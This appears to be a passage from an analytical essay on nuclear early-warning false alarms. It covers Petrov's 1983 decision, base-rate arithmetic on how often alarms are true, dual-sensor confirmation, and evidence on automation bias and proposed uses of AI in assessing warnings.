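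One warning may have nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, recalled that his assistant William Odom woke him at 3 a.m. with news of a Soviet attack. One minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone Carter, Odom called back to say it was a false alarm. Borja and Ramana date this to November 1979. Kimball dates it to June 1980 but blames software that simulated an attack, which caused the November alarm. If Brzezinski remembered correctly, he heard about the warning before he heard that the duty officers doubted it, much as the Kenwood principal saw the gun alert but missed its cancellation.

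### What Petrov did

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched several missiles. According to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), they had mistaken sunlight and clouds for missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite command centre, looked for visual confirmation of a launch. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how he then judged the alarm false and reported this to a higher command centre.

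Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. Messmer writes that he knew the system was new and relatively untested, and that he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles. Sankaran quotes him as saying, "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles."

Petrov also had no confirmation from ground radar. At first, this was weak evidence of a false alarm, because the radars could not yet have detected missiles rising from American soil. Podvig points out that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had no radars far enough forward to detect missiles early.

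Petrov also said he had a "funny feeling" in his gut and did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. Almost no documents about Soviet nuclear incidents are available, so accounts rely heavily on memoirs and interviews. Petrov may have felt sure of some of these reasons only afterwards.

Popular versions of the story add two claims that are harder to support. One is that he kept the alarm from his superiors. Kimball, for example, writes that he refused to pass it to Moscow, but Podvig and Sankaran both write that he reported it as a false alarm.

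The other claim is that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. Miller (2021) writes that the world "came within a phone call of nuclear annihilation". Podvig's account of Soviet procedure makes this doubtful. If Petrov had reported the attack as real, other officers would probably have had to validate the warning before the General Staff contacted the country's leaders. The leaders could then have issued a "preliminary command", which made a launch physically possible but didn't order one. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, the leaders could have decided not to retaliate, especially against a single missile.

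A mistake by Petrov would still have been dangerous. Relations between the two countries were very tense that autumn, and leaders might have issued the preliminary command fairly readily because it wasn't a launch order. But several other people would have had a chance to catch the error.

Soviet leaders could wait because they expected to have enough weapons left to retaliate after an attack. Under the assumptions in a Soviet document that Podvig cites, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A country that can retaliate after an attack loses less by ignoring a true warning, so it should require stronger evidence before launching. Kimball makes a similar argument about present-day American and Russian forces, many of which could withstand even a massive attack.

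### How likely a warning is to be true

Suppose a real attack happens once in 1,000 years on average, and the warning system always detects it but also gives one false alarm a year. In 1,000 years, the system gives 1,000 false alarms and one true one, so about one alarm in 1,000 is true. If engineers reduce false alarms to one a century, there are ten false alarms for each true one, so one alarm in 11 is true.

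These rates are only illustrative, since nobody knows how likely an attack is. That likelihood also changes with events. The last column below assumes a crisis in which the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each day and false alarms are no more common than usual.

| False alarms | Predictive value in ordinary times | Predictive value in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 0.1% | 27% |
| One a century | 9% | 97% |
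| One in 10,000 years | 91% | 99.97% |

If a system gives one false alarm a century, an officer should think an alarm is probably false in ordinary times but almost certainly true in the crisis. Even a 97% chance of attack leaves a 3% chance that launching would start a war. None of the systems in the table meets the 99.99% standard worked out earlier for catastrophic mistakes, even in the crisis.

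Reducing false alarms from one a year to one a century would increase the expected number of mistaken launches only if people became more than 100 times as likely to launch on each false alarm. The historical record is far too small to show whether this could happen. Even if each of the four American alarms and Petrov's had carried a 10% chance of a mistaken launch, the chance of no launches would have been 59%.

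An officer who served for 20 years with the once-a-century system would have about an 82% chance of never encountering a false alarm. She would have to judge the system mostly by its reputation. In ordinary times, its first alarm would have a 91% chance of being false, but if she knew only that the system had worked for decades without a false alarm, she might assume that the alarm was almost certainly true.

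### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

The American system tries to confirm each warning with two kinds of sensor that detect different physical effects, a principle called *dual phenomenology*. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch. Ground radars later track the missile by bouncing radio waves off it. A reflection that a satellite registers as engine heat shouldn't also appear on radar as a moving object.

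Suppose the satellites falsely show an attack once a year, and the radars have a one-in-1,000 chance of falsely showing one at the same time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong at once every 1,000 years. If real attacks are also expected once in 1,000 years, half of the alarms shown by both systems would be true, compared with one in 1,001 for the satellites alone.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the errors aren't independent. If just 1% of the satellites' false alarms had a cause that also affected the radar data, both systems would give a false alarm at the same time about once every 91 years, and only about one confirmed alarm in 12 would be true. A shared computer could be such a cause. In November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors were right, but the equipment that processed or transmitted their data introduced errors. Officers recognised the errors because some sensor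 data also reached them directly.

Two sensors can also correctly detect a real rocket that isn't part of an attack, as in the Soviet training exercise of March 1980. In January 1995, a research rocket launched from Norway looked to Russian radar operators like the start of an American attack. According to Kimball, President Boris Yeltsin said he activated his mobile nuclear command system in response. Officers can dismiss an alarm like this only if they know where the rocket is going or why it was launched.

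Confirmation also takes time. Hart and Goldwater estimate that the northern radars would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after the satellites did. That delay is acceptable in a flight of about 30 minutes, but a submarine can fire from much closer. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false warning of a submarine missile off the coast of Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski afterwards that the warning had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

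### Would Petrov have trusted a better system?

Miller, then a doctoral student in political science at MIT, argues that people examine an automated system less critically as it becomes more reliable and useful. She therefore expects automation bias and complacency to be most dangerous in nuclear systems that are highly automated and almost always right. She writes that Petrov "might not have hesitated" if the Soviet system had been highly reliable and well tested.

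Miller calls this the "lumberjack effect", but that term comes from research on the degree of automation, not the rate of false alarms. The Berlin students' behaviour with their most reliable alarms supports her argument more directly.

A more reliable system would have removed one of Petrov's reasons for doubt, but it would still have shown only five missiles. Suppose a false alarm was 50 times as likely as a real attack to show so few. If the system gave one false alarm a century in ordinary times, seeing only five would lower the chance of a real attack from one in 11 to about one in 500. An officer who considered the number of missiles would still have had good reason to call the alarm false.

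In the crisis described above, the same clue would lower the chance of a real attack only from 97% to about 42%. With a system that gave one false alarm a year, it would lower the chance from 27% to less than 1%. So the system's reliability could matter a great deal in a crisis, even to someone who reasoned well. Reliability would also matter more if a false alarm showed hundreds of missiles, as one did in November 1979.

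An officer's trust in a warning system could affect whether he looks for other evidence. Petrov checked for visual confirmation, which he might not have done if he had thought the satellites were never wrong. This is the most plausible form of Miller's argument, but Petrov's case can't test it because he encountered only one alarm from one system.

### A simulated crisis

An experiment in an undergraduate thesis posted on an online forum comes closer to testing the argument. Its 113 participants imagined five crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they read 25 indicators of whether North Korea was about to launch a nuclear attack. They then had to estimate the probability of an attack and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike, all within one minute and 45 seconds.

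One group saw only the indicators. Two others also received a risk assessment, supposedly from an AI system trained on military data, though the researcher had manipulated it. The first four crises were practice, and participants learned after each one whether North Korea had launched. One of the AI groups received reasonable advice every time, while the other received one false alarm, a clearly excessive warning about a low-risk situation.

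In the fifth crisis, the indicators didn't suggest a high risk, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of attack and recommended a strike.

| Group | Share that launched a strike |
|---|---|
| AI had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI had failed once | 9.1% |
| No AI | 8.8% |

People who had seen only good advice were more than three times as likely to launch as those with no AI. A single earlier false alarm removed almost all of this effect, which fits the earlier evidence that experiencing failures in training makes people check more. This experiment varied whether people had encountered a false alarm, unlike most of the experiments on AI advice described so far, so it is directly relevant to Miller's argument.

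The experiment is still weak evidence about real commanders. The percentages are consistent with 11 launches among 35 people, four among 44 and three among 34, so the main result depends on about eight extra launches. The true difference between the reliable-AI and no-AI groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points. About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and all knew that their decisions would harm nobody. They also had only four rounds to learn to trust the AI, whereas a real officer might use a system for years.

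No group received the same advice from a person. Participants might have followed a trusted human analyst just as readily, in which case the result would show deference to advisers in general rather than automation bias. The AI both estimated the risk and recommended a strike, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the recommendation.

The AI's assessment used the same 25 indicators that participants could read, so it wasn't independent confirmation. But participants who thought the AI interpreted the indicators better than they could had some reason to follow it, especially after four good assessments. The experiment also tested people only on a false alarm. Those who had seen the AI fail might have dismissed a correct warning just as quickly, which would be a cry-wolf effect.

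### AI in nuclear warning

Most of the recent proposals would use AI to assess warnings and leave the launch decision to people. Messmer reports that Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions. Such an agreement wouldn't stop a leader from launching in response to a false warning from AI.

Messmer thinks AI could give leaders more time by analysing sensor data faster than people can. But she fears that it could report an attack that isn't happening, and that officers may be unable to find out why. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) adds that fear of missing an attack may push governments to adopt AI faster. It also reports a common concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to train such systems properly.

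The political scientist Austin Long is less worried about false alarms. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he suggests that AI could combine infrared and radar data with records of past launches and intelligence about an adversary's forces. He considers the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with the risk from the existing, partly automated system, but gives no error rates to support this. Even if he is right, people might be more willing to act on the false alarms that remained.

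Using AI to combine the data could also make false alarms harder to recognise. In 1979 and 1980, officers compared the processed warning with what the sensors showed. Officers who saw only the AI's conclusion would lose that cross-check. They could keep it if the satellite and radar data still reached them separately, by routes the AI couldn't affect.

Sankaran proposes using AI to look for evidence that an alarm is false. He suggests training it on past false alarms and having it analyze each warning from several perspectives, so that leaders under great pressure would hear an argument for restraint.

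It would be hard to tell whether such a system worked. A program that called every alarm false would have been right every time so far but would be useless in a real attack. There are only a few serious false alarms to train a system on. The thousands of minor detections could provide more data but may not resemble the rare cases that fool trained staff.

Simpler software can already expose some errors. After June 1980, NORAD added programs to check that its outgoing messages matched the data it had put into them. Such a check needs no examples of past attacks, and it could have caught the stray 2s immediately. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, concluded that the check and other changes should prevent similar false alerts.

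Leaders might also ignore an AI that advised restraint. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a simulated nuclear crisis in which workshop participants tended to trust the AI when it supported their existing views and dismiss it when it didn't. If leaders behave the same way, those who already expect an attack would be the least likely to listen. This evidence is only suggestive, because the workshop gathered participants' impressions and didn't measure how much the AI changed their decisions.

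Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion recommended testing officers and AI together, not just the AI. A realistic test would include false alarms that officers didn't know were tests, like the artificial threats that airport screeners see. But test data can be mistaken for a real attack, as in November 1979, when a test scenario entered the live system and set off an alarm. NORAD has since built a separate test facility, where staff can practise without that danger, though they will know that no real missiles are coming.
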